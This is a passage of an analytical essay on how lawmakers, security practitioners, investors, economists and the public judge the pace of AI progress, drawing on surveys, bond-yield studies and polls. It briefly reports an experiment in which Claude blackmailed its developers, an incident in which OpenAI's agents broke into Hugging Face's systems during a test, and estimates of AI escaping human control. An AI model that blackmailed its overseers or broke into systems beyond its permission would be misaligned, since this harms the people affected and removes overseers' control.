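Karpathy's explanation also gives a reason to doubt the judgment of his second group. If AI has improved most at tasks a computer can check, programmers see it at its best. A programmer who watches an agent do a week's work in an afternoon may conclude that it could do a social worker's job just as fast, even though a computer can't quickly check the results of social work. Her experience is a poor guide to work in general, just as a free user's experience is a poor guide to the strongest models.

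Heavy users of AI are also self-selected, because people who find it useful pay for it and keep using it, while those who don't leave. OpenAI's adoption study found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up and had tried twice as many kinds of task, but it left out anyone who sent nothing in the 28 days after creating an account. Even in a complete sample, growing use would show that people had found more to do with AI, but it would be little evidence of how well the AI did it.

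Laboratory employees have other reasons to believe in fast progress. Many own shares in their companies, whose value depends on what investors expect of AI, and their work seems more important if AI is about to transform the world. They also spend their days with people who think the same. All of this can influence them even if they are honest. People outside the laboratories have motives too. Axios's manager worries that AI threatens his job, and he may find it comforting to conclude that it can do little more than write decent emails.

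We can judge which group is mistaken from past forecasts, but not from motives. In their clearest errors about AI benchmarks so far, well-informed people have mostly underestimated progress, which counts against the idea that knowledge of AI simply produces hype. But benchmarks consist largely of tasks with checkable answers, where heavy users' judgments should be most reliable. Their views on how soon AI will replace social workers or run companies have been tested much less.

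## Legislators, officials and security professionals

Lawmakers and senior officials can make rules for AI companies whether or not they know much about AI. Pollsters rarely get them to answer questions and almost never get them to take a knowledge test, so most of the evidence about their awareness comes from speeches, hearings and a few confidential surveys.

### What members of Congress say in public

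An informal study, which cost about $300, used language models to score every member of the US Congress on their public statements about AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, searched the web for the statements, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored them on three scales: how "AGI-pilled" the member was (slang for taking the prospect of AGI seriously), how worried they were about AI as a danger to humanity, and how focused they were on competition with China. On the China scale, a member scored 0 for never mentioning China, 50 for citing it as one reason among several, and 100 for citing it as the only reason. The researcher compared the scores with ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that follows Congress.

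Only about 20 members of Congress, or 4%, appeared to take AGI seriously, and ideology did not explain which ones. The researcher named ten Republicans, ten Democrats and one independent, Bernie Sanders. But most of the members who seemed most worried about AI threatening humanity's survival were Democrats.

Claude found no substantial statement about AI from 151 members of Congress, more than a quarter of the total, but these members may still be well informed. A senator on the intelligence committee might hear classified briefings on AI's hacking abilities and say nothing in public, because the law forbids it and her voters care more about issues like hospital bills. The study would rank her far below a colleague who warned of superintelligence in a speech that an aide wrote and that he hadn't read before giving it.

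The scoring is also weak, because GPT-4o seems to have given high scores to grand language. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, made the list for saying that AI would probably be one of the century's most consequential technologies. Someone who expects AI to advance no further than good office software could say the same. The evidence for Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, was a 2023 podcast he did with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could kill everyone. The researcher spot-checked the results and found few errors in the quotations, but acknowledged that the scores were noisy. If two people independently scored a sample of the same statements, their agreement would show how far to trust the model's scores.

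A few of the statements show knowledge of where AI stands or how it is changing. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who programmed neural networks in the 1990s, has talked about exponential growth in AI's abilities. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, said in July 2025 that the era of AI agents was beginning. Seven months later, hardly any Americans named agents as the first kind of AI that came to mind.

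The researcher concluded that members who know the technology fear it, based on Foster, Lieu and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who was studying for a master's degree in machine learning at 75. But the researcher started with the members who spoke most strongly about safety and then looked at their training. A fair test would include every member with technical training, worried or not. Beyer may also have enrolled because AI already worried him.

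### Questions at a hearing

Several members on the list spoke at a June 2025 hearing on AI held by the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, treated the hearing as a sign of a wider shift and said the lawmakers showed a level of "situational awareness" that would have been unthinkable months earlier.

Some of their questions are better evidence of this than others. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up a recent experiment in which Claude had blackmailed its developers. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about the risks of AI that automates AI research. In each office, the member or an aide had followed the field closely enough to know about these subjects. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a country could lose control of a superintelligent system, but she was building on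 what a witness had just told the committee.

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members." If he was right, many of them learned something, which is good evidence that a hearing can raise awareness but also suggests that their awareness had been low beforehand. The hearing provides no evidence about the several hundred members who were not there.

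Transformer acknowledged that its reading might be wishful thinking, and that Washington had a similar burst of interest in the spring of 2023. The study of public statements also gives little sign of a general rise in awareness. It found only about 20 members who took AGI seriously, even though it was run at least three months after the hearing, using a model Anthropic hadn't released until then.

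### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Confidential surveys avoid some of these problems because officials do not have to think about how their answers will look to voters. An early example, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 524 local policymakers in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The two rounds capture changes in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to the version later published in *PLOS ONE*.

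Officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than six points. But their expectations of AI's specific impacts did not change significantly, so ChatGPT apparently changed their views on regulation much more than their views on what AI would do. Someone who saw only the regulation results could have wrongly concluded that officials had learned a great deal about AI.

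At least two explanations are plausible. Officials who had never thought about AI policy may have had to form an opinion once residents and reporters began to ask about it. Alternatively, officials' expectations may have shifted by a few points on many questions, too little for a survey of about 500 people to detect on any single question.

Just over half of the local officials surveyed felt inadequately informed about AI. This finding has the usual weaknesses of self-reports, but people have less reason to exaggerate their ignorance than their knowledge. The survey is also old, so its results are a baseline for later surveys but don't show what local officials know now.

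### National security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more senior people about more recent systems. The study, for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, collected answers from 111 people between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior staff of the National Security Council.

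The researchers asked respondents by what year they thought AGI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived, and asked them to estimate the probability of several bad outcomes. The 2040 figure in this table comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), and the rest come from the report.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Best guess for AGI | 2032 (median) |
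| Year by which AGI is 90% likely | 2040 (median) |
| Best guess for the move from AGI to superintelligence | 2038 (median) |
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | 33% (median); the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents put it at 10% or higher |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years | Most respondents put it below 1% |

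The 33% is the median probability respondents gave for AI escaping human control, but the press release presents it as the share of respondents who expected this to happen. Tkeshelashvili went further at the launch event, saying that respondents were "very confident" of this outcome (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*), but a median of 33% does not support that claim.

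Respondents typically saw a one-in-three chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but most put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 below 10%, even though that is a much longer period. They may think people could lose control of AI without mass deaths, or they may have been thinking of smaller failures, such as an agent that breaks out of a test environment. The press release, however, describes the scenario as one with no way to regain control, which is much worse than an escaped agent.

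Of the 56 people who gave usable answers about both the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they found acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that level. This was the survey's most publicized result, but it represents only about 34 of the 111 respondents. Others may have agreed, but 24% of those who answered the question about acceptable risk were too uncertain to name a limit.

### Why 2032 and 2050 are not rival forecasts

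In a survey that partly overlapped with this one, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave 2050 as the date for AGI. The two surveys had different questions, so the 18-year gap between the answers doesn't show that security officials expect AGI that much sooner than AI specialists do.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues defined AGI-like systems as future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. A system could meet that definition inside a laboratory, whatever it cost. LEAP's definition is stricter because it sets conditions on sale, cost and agreement among panelists, which should push its date later. But "all domains" might include plumbing and surgery, which LEAP leaves out, so it is impossible to say how many of the 18 years come from the difference in definitions.

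The report describes the dates its respondents gave as close to those of professional forecasters. One of its two sources for this comparison is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "weakly general" AI, which is a lower bar than human-level intelligence in all domains.

The institute also recruited differently, inviting 350 people through its professional networks, asking participants to suggest others, and offering $150 for a survey that took 30 to 50 minutes. As the report acknowledges, the sample does not represent the national security community. It probably includes too many people who consider AI important, because security professionals who work on unrelated subjects and think AI is a fad would have been unlikely to receive an invitation or accept one. More than 93% of participants had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form, and 55% listed technology or technology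 policy as an area of expertise.

The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey as a project partner, campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The think tank's policy is that funders do not determine its conclusions, and two of the report's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs LEAP. The larger concern is that the project's name, the AI Risk Barometer, may have affected who agreed to take part.

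Many respondents were also new to this kind of forecasting. Seventeen gave years in an impossible order, such as a 90% date before their best guess, and the researchers dropped their outer estimates. The 2040 figure is therefore based on at most 94 people. Another 20 said the move from AGI to superintelligence would never happen, which the median year of 2038 does not show.

Researchers would have to ask officials and AI specialists the same question, with the same definition of human-level AI, to find out whether the two groups disagree. The survey does show that many people who work on AI inside the American security establishment take the early 2030s seriously as a date for human-level AI.

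The survey closed six days before OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Tkeshelashvili expected that this and similar incidents would have changed the answers. Asking the same questions again would show how much the answers changed, though any change might reflect greater fear as well as better knowledge.

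### How practitioners rate their colleagues

When asked about the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding of AI, almost all respondents said the community underestimates how fast AI is progressing. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. As measured by METR's time horizon, the strongest model on its chart in May 2026 could complete tasks at least 270 times as long as the best model of March 2023 could.

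These respondents were describing other people, and they were asked to identify a gap, which invited criticism. Specialists in any field tend to think their colleagues neglect it. Aschenbrenner's estimate that only a few hundred people understood AI has the same weakness. Still, many of the respondents have sat in the meetings they describe, and their complaints were specific. Some described colleagues who were only beginning conversations that specialists had held years earlier.

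A few saw errors in both directions. One thought leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, and underestimate how hard it is to fit language models into military equipment. An officer who makes that mistake could buy too much of today's AI and fail to plan for what comes later.

Many respondents traced the problem to a lack of technical staff. If an agency cannot test a model itself, it has to take the seller's word for what the model does. Officials will believe exaggerated claims if they trust the seller, and may dismiss true ones if they have learned to distrust salesmen. A briefing from another company would not help much in either case, because their awareness would still depend on whom they believe.

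According to the press release, 87% of respondents agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from openly available data, but only 6% ranked this among the top three threats. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a shortage of expertise may keep the community from seeing what the capability implies. That is possible, but respondents could choose only three threats, and someone who fully understands this danger may still be more worried about biological weapons.

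### Policymakers' own use of AI

Officials might learn about AI by using it. Between February 3 and April 20, 2026, the consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 people in and around the federal government. Six in ten said they used AI at least daily, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*. The share who said AI informs their view of a topic rose from 17% in 2025 to 27%.

| | Republicans | Democrats |
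|---|---|---|
| Use AI daily | 69% | 57% |
| Find AI helpful in shaping their views | 30% | 23% |
| Do not use AI in their daily work | 5% | 13% |

It is unclear how many of these people make policy. Axios describes them as policymakers and senior staff, but its *AI+ Government* newsletter calls the same 2,060 people senior staffers. Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) adds "key opinion formers" to the list. Congress has only 535 voting members, so most of the sample must be other people. Staff matter because they draft bills and questions for hearings, but their habits are weak evidence of those of a 75-year-old committee chairman.

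The tasks they use AI for also limit what they can learn about its progress. The most common uses were background research (42%), writing and editing (40%) and brainstorming (34%). If Karpathy is right that AI has improved most at programming and other technical work, an aide could use a chatbot for these tasks every day for a year and still miss most of the progress.

Democrats use AI less than Republicans and want more regulation of it. Penta Group scored candidates in the June 2026 primaries from −100 (stop AI) to +100 (unleash it), and Democrats averaged −31 while Republicans averaged +34. Democrats may fear AI because they are unfamiliar with it, or avoid it because they know its faults, and the data don't show which. The gap may also have little to do with knowledge of AI, since the parties disagree about regulating many industries that both understand.

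### Briefings in Britain

In June 2025, Transformer reported on documents showing that Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, and technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had met many people from the AI field in the preceding months. Kyle had met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, so few politicians had better access to the people who see new systems first.

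A record of a meeting shows only that a minister had an opportunity to learn about AI progress. The head of an AI company may spend the meeting on copyright law or a site for a data center, and has an interest in what the minister comes to believe. Britain also has a source inside the government, the AI Security Institute, which can check some of what companies claim. In August 2026 it published its own report on a security incident. But what the institute's testers know does not automatically reach ministers, let alone backbench members of Parliament.

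### Same warnings, different policies

The policies politicians support are an unreliable guide to what they know about AI, though observers often treat them as one. When Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, Transformer wrote that this "certainly does not reflect situational awareness," in the same issue that praised the June 2025 hearing. But a senator who expects AGI by 2028 might support the moratorium because she believes, perhaps wrongly, that fifty sets of state rules would let China build it first.

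Members at the hearing proposed different responses to the same testimony. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, announced a bill to require that AGI share human values and obey the laws that apply to people. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an international agreement modeled on the Geneva Conventions. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, stressed independent checks on safety standards.

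Differences are wider still among the 21 members of Congress whom the study of public statements identified as taking AGI seriously. Seven of them, six Republicans and one Democrat, seemed concerned mainly or only that the United States might lose a race with China. Yet the Democrat, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, introduced a bill in March 2026 to restrict the military's use of AI in lethal force, domestic surveillance and nuclear weapons, a policy that would have been hard to predict from her statements about the race.

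The Pentagon, by contrast, wrote in its AI strategy of January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," as quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, so whoever wrote that sentence had heard the warning that AI might not do so and judged delay to be worse. In a June memorandum, the president then told the Pentagon to adopt the most advanced models faster.

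Officials also reacted in different ways to the Hugging Face incident. In early August 2026, a Republican and a Democrat on a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, while a group of Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records, which kept open the possibility of legal action. Neither action shows how much the officials already understood.

People who agree on the facts and forecasts can still disagree about how much danger to accept. The security survey asked how high a risk of catastrophe society should tolerate in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Thirty-five percent of respondents set the limit below 1%, while 12% set it at 20% or higher. Two officials at those extremes who both put the risk at 5% could give a president opposite advice.

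## Investors, executives and economists

Investors can lose a fortune by misjudging AI, a risk that officials may not face. Investors' trades also leave a public record of what they expect. Suppose a company's shares will be worth $200 if AI agents become reliable next year and $50 if they don't. A share price of $80 then implies about a 20% chance that they will, ignoring interest and traders' dislike of risk. Traders who bet more money have more influence on the price, so this estimate can be far from what most people in the market think.

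### Why fast AI progress should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that share prices are a poor gauge of expectations about AI. Investors would pay more for a chipmaker's shares if they expected AI to make the company rich, but less if they expected AI to kill everyone. They recommended watching long-term real interest rates, the rates lenders earn after inflation, because these should rise in both cases.

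People save to have money later. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in a decade has little reason to save now, and someone who expects to be dead has none. If many people stop saving and try to borrow, borrowers have to offer more to attract the remaining lenders. Economists call the simplest version of this the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate. ρ is how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it, and σ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption over time. In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. Growth of 2% a year then gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30%, their threshold for "explosive" growth, gives 31%. With 2% growth and a 5% annual chance of extinction, the rate would be about 8%.

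Real interest rates in their data had never gone above 5%, and the US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%. They concluded that either investors thought such AI was unlikely for decades, or the market was badly wrong and anyone who knew better could make money.

Some evidence supports the theory at ordinary growth rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Chow and colleagues also found that real rates rose when forecasters raised their expectations of long-term growth. No country has grown at 30% a year for long, so the argument about growth that fast rests on theory.

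Rates have not come close to such levels since. The American 30-year real rate was roughly 2.5% for much of 2025. Klein found in the economics newsletter The Overshoot that real yields were still well below their level at the start of the 1990s productivity boom. In March 2026, on the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still explaining why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

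### What low rates can rule out

The 31% figure assumes that everyone is certain of explosive growth. If investors think it is only possible, the effect is much smaller. A bond's payment would be worth almost nothing to its owner in a world of vast abundance, and nothing at all after extinction. If investors put the chance of either at *p* by the time the bond matures in *h* years, they should pay a fraction *p* less for it, which raises the yearly rate by about

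−ln(1 − p) / h

| Chance that the payment will be worthless | Rise in 10-year rate | Rise in 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

Low ten-year rates are therefore good evidence that investors did not expect a transformation within ten years. They are much weaker evidence about what investors expected over thirty years, since a 10% chance of a transformation in that period would add less than half a percentage point to rates.

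Other forces can easily move rates by that much. The American 30-year real rate was still below zero in March 2022 and reached 1.6% by December. For AI to have caused the whole rise, investors would have had to raise their estimate of the chance of a transformation by almost 40 percentage points in nine months, most of them before ChatGPT existed. A far better explanation is that the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation. Government policy can also push rates down. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite Federal Reserve governor Stephen Miran's argument that tariffs and other fiscal measures were strongly lowering the natural rate, the real rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slumps.

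It is also possible that a few investors expect rapid change but can't move the market. Pension funds and central banks buy government bonds for reasons that have little to do with AI. An investor who bets against long-term bonds profits only if other investors change their minds before she has to close her position, and she pays interest in the meantime. She also can't collect if she is right because AI kills everyone. Chow and colleagues reply that the reward for correcting the market would be at least $1 trillion in US government bonds alone. But an investor could still run out of money while waiting for it.

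People may also not expect to share in the growth. A translator who thinks AI will make the country rich and leave her unemployed has good reason to save more, and saving of this kind would lower interest rates. Chow and colleagues think this matters less than it seems, because wealthy people's savings have more effect on rates.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another objection, that growth from AI might come from new goods instead of more of the old ones. A patient with an incurable disease might want more money in a future where AI has found a cure than she does today, when she can't buy one.

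### Bond yields around model releases

If beliefs about AI affect interest rates, rates should move when investors learn something new about AI. Andrews and Farboodi tested this on US government bonds in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). By July 2026 they had extended the study to 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

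Bond yields, the returns that buyers get at current prices, fell around these dates by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities. They were still lower about six weeks later. Chow and colleagues argue that news of rapid AI progress should instead raise yields.

Andrews and Farboodi used the forecasting site Metaculus to separate impressive releases from disappointing ones. For 17 of the release dates, forecasters' median date for general AI moved closer, and for the other 13 it moved further away. They then picked random dates from the same years 5,000 times to see how often chance would produce equally large changes in bond yields. The table gives the resulting p-values, corrected for the number of bonds they tested. A value below 0.05 means chance would produce such a result less than one time in twenty.

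| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| 17 after which forecasters expected general AI sooner | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 13 after which they expected it later | 0.976 | 0.744 |

The result doesn't depend on any single release, and yields also fell around the impressive releases of 2025, which the first version of the study did not include. A stricter test, which does not assume that labs choose release dates at random, gave weaker results, with a p-value of 0.080 for all releases in the shorter window and 0.150 in the longer one.

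Yields usually began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Outsiders sometimes see models early, but METR, for example, got GPT-4.5 only a week before the public did, which is too late to explain a fall that starts two or three weeks ahead. News of the releases may have spread earlier from inside the laboratories, or something else may have moved yields at those times.

It is also unclear what investors were thinking. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release reduced expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or reduced the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. If the growth effect were real and lasting, 30 releases would have cut expected growth by about 1.5 points a year. Hardly anyone says better AI will do this, so the simple model is probably wrong.

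Bond yields could also have fallen even if investors expect faster growth. AI may mainly enrich people who already own shares, and they may save much of the gain by buying safe bonds. Faster growth would also raise tax revenue, making government debt safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more and, if markets fully priced it in, lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. But yields on corporate bonds fell too, and the price of insurance against a US government default barely changed, so safer government debt is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

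*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. One possible reading is that investors expect the gains from open models to spread more widely.

Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the S&P 500 or in the shares of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Bond traders seem to pay attention to AI progress, but their reaction doesn't show how fast they think it is.

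### Two falls in share prices

Share prices sometimes react late to public information. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost about 17% of its market value because the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, led investors to question whether American companies could compete (Buchwald, 2026, *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained*). DeepSeek had released R1, the model that alarmed them, a week earlier. It had reported the low cost of training an earlier model in December, so a trader who read technical reports could have known most of this information for a month.

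The fall shows that investors can be slow to notice developments in AI, but it is less clear whether they understood them once they noticed. Cheaper models could lower demand for chips because each task needs fewer of them, or raise it because people use AI much more. Nvidia's shares recovered within months.

In July 2026, some memory-chip shares fell by about 30%, and semiconductor stocks had their worst month since 2002. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, attributes the fall to worries about heavy spending on AI without clear returns. That spending had been public for months, so investors had changed their minds about known facts. Prices then fell further because banks demanded more collateral from investors who had borrowed to buy shares, and those investors had to sell. A fall of this kind is poor evidence that anyone had learned something new about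 AI.

### Aschenbrenner's fund

Aschenbrenner was one of the investors who had to sell. His fund was a bet that awareness of AI progress was uneven. If only a few hundred people understood what was coming, shares in the companies that would benefit were underpriced and would rise as other investors came to understand it too.

Fortune (2026) reported from the fund's public filings that it had invested heavily in electricity and computing capacity. Its largest listed holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) reported that the first-quarter filing listed $13.68 billion of positions, including $8.46 billion of put options on almost every major AI chip company. Puts gain value when shares fall. The filing counts them at the value of the shares they cover, which is usually far more than the options cost.

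Judging by that filing, the fund stood to profit if chip shares fell. About ten weeks after the filing appeared, such a fall nearly destroyed the fund. The fund may have sold the puts by then, and the filings leave out short positions and foreign investments, so they are a poor guide to what Aschenbrenner believed at any given moment.

The fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. But it had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own, Roytburg reports, citing the Wall Street Journal. With that much debt, a 20% to 25% fall in the value of its investments would wipe out the fund's own money. At the end of July, the fund sold most of its listed shares to Citadel, a larger hedge fund, for more than 10% below market value. Roytburg puts its capital at $45 billion before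 the crisis and, citing the Journal, $10 billion after it. Entrepreneur's *This 24-Year-Old Hedge Fund Prodigy Was Called the 'Nostradamus of AI'* puts the figures at about $30 billion and $8 billion.

Even so, the fund was up 88.5% for the year by the end of September (Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026)). A dollar invested in January grew to $5.39 by July, then lost 65% of its value in the third quarter, leaving about $1.89.

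Neither the gains nor the losses are good evidence about when AGI will arrive. The fund made money when other investors bought the same kinds of shares, and they could have been following a fashion that had little to do with AGI. Aschenbrenner did foresee that companies would build power plants and data centers on a huge scale, but companies can build too many of them. He is also well known partly because his bets paid off so well at first, and few people write about investors whose equally bold theories failed. The July losses don't refute him either, because a lender's demand for collateral in 2026 has no bearing on what AI can do in 2027. Some of the shares recovered soon after he sold them.

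His forecasts for Anthropic's revenue are a better test because they can eventually be checked against the company's accounts. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) reports that the fund expects annualized revenue of between $420 billion and $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027. Analysts on average expect $130 billion, but that is a total for the whole year, while the fund's figures are a rate at the end of it. If Anthropic's sales quadrupled steadily during 2027, the year-end rate would be nearly twice the year's average. The fund's lower figure would then correspond to about $230 billion for the year, still far above what the analysts expect. But if his forecasts prove right, that would mainly show that he understood demand for AI better than the analysts did, and AGI could still be decades away.

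### Executives' spending

Executives' spending on AI can also reflect what they expect from it, but is hard to interpret. One executive might expand her company's use of AI before it makes any profit because she expects the next models to be much better, while another might do so because his board told him to copy a competitor. Only the first needs to be aware of how AI is progressing. To tell them apart, researchers could ask executives how long a task they expect AI agents to be able to complete next year, and whether their plans depend on the answer.

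Companies that build AI infrastructure are making especially large bets. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) inferred how much growth would justify the investment of the largest American technology companies. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, this spending and industry forecasts together imply high expected growth in the whole economy, but with great uncertainty. The inference assumes that executives invest because they expect the growth. Some may be spending mainly because they fear falling behind their rivals, which could lead all of them to invest more than any thinks wise.

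### What economists expect

Many economists expect AI to advance quickly without transforming the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey from October 2025 to February 2026 of 401 members of the public, 69 economists, 52 specialists working in the AI industry or on AI policy, and 38 people with strong forecasting records. The median respondent in every group expected substantial progress in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only about 2.5% a year, somewhat above the typical official forecast of about 2%.

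The institute also asked about a scenario in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave it a 14% chance. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists what they expected to happen to the US economy if it came true:

| | 2025 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Productivity growth | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 59% | 55% |
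| Unemployment | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

Even if AI could do most human work, these economists expect growth of 3.5% a year, far below the 30% that Chow and colleagues define as explosive. The economy would double in 20 years at 3.5%, compared with less than three years at 30%. The economists do expect serious disruption to jobs, with AI causing about half of the fall in workforce participation, or 10 million lost jobs.

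The study found that experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable it would become. This fits LEAP's finding that economists' forecasts of AI progress differ little from those of other experts. In an earlier survey that Chow and colleagues cite, economists had seemed more skeptical about the technology itself. Their median date for human-level machine intelligence was after 2070, while AI researchers' was before 2050, though the answers depended on how the question was worded.

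Economists disagree mainly about how much the slowest steps hold everything else back. An AI that designs a promising drug in an afternoon doesn't shorten clinical trials, and a company can't use a better factory design until someone has built the factory. Economists who expect such bottlenecks to persist can forecast modest growth while fully accepting the rapid scenario. Those who expect explosive growth think AI and robots would remove most of the bottlenecks, partly by building the factories. Knowing AI's time horizon can't settle the disagreement, because it measures what models can do, not how quickly the rest of the economy can change.

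Investors who share the economists' view would have little reason to demand higher interest rates. With σ at 1, raising growth from 2.4% to 3.5% adds 1.1 points to the real rate, so a 14% chance of that increase adds about 0.15 points. An investor could read every METR report, take the rapid scenario seriously, and still lend to the government for 30 years at 2.5%.

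## Polls before and after major AI news

Pollsters can ask people directly what they think, whereas bond yields can move around a model release without showing what traders were thinking. Pollsters had many events to ask about in the summer and autumn of 2026, when companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems, researchers resigned with public warnings, and the heads of AI companies called for slower development.

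Comparing polls from before and after major AI news is a natural experiment, since researchers don't control when people learn the news. It is a weak one because everyone lived through the same months, so no control group shows how opinion would have changed without the news. The events also came close together, during an election campaign and a war with Iran, and pollsters seldom repeat a question word for word. The difference between two polls therefore combines the effect of the news with other changes in opinion, differences in wording and sampling, and chance.

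### ChatGPT and a warning in early 2026

Few pollsters had asked useful questions about AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Pew's awareness series, for example, began a few weeks afterwards. Hatz and colleagues' survey of local officials was an exception, and it found that the officials' views on regulation changed much more than their expectations of AI.

Research!America, a group that surveys Americans about medical and scientific research, has a longer series of polls asking whether AI has "tremendous potential" to improve people's lives or presents "significant risks" to their quality of life. The share choosing risks rose from about 33% in the first survey to 49% in January 2026, according to the group's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026). The article dates the first survey to 2020, but a note on its chart dates it to August 2023, after ChatGPT's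 release.

Research!America's poll question does not measure how informed respondents are, so it cannot support the organization's conclusion that people see more risk as they become better informed. For example, a copywriter who has lost clients to a chatbot might switch answers from "potential" to "risks" without learning anything about how fast AI is improving.

In February 2026, an essay by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer, *Something Big Is Happening*, spread widely online. It warned that most people had not noticed how far AI had come. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,741 voters surveyed between February 5 and 18 expected AI to make their lives significantly different within five years. Without an earlier survey for comparison, nobody can tell whether the essay contributed to that figure.

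In Pew's next survey, which began on February 17, the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI was only one percentage point higher than in June 2025. If the essay raised attention, it probably did so mostly among people who were already following AI. Change Research also found that 63% of voters had never heard of Anthropic, whose chief executive would play a large part in the autumn's news.

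### Who noticed the calls to slow down

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed with its call to control the pace of progress.

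In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, 69% said they had followed the news about calls for an AI slowdown, and 55% thought slowing down would be good. The 69% figure is self-reported and measures awareness only of that news story.

Many people already supported a slowdown. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) poll in October 2025, nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe. The institute campaigns for such policies, and its wording linked slowness to safety, which probably raised the figures. They are not comparable with the 55%, but they suggest that the executives did not create the public's wish for a slowdown.

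Most people also distrusted those executives. In May, 78% of adults thought AI companies were encouraging AI use to give themselves more power (CBS News, 2026). In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. Many people who wanted a slowdown may therefore have reached that view on their own, and some may have taken the executives' warnings as an admission of wrongdoing.

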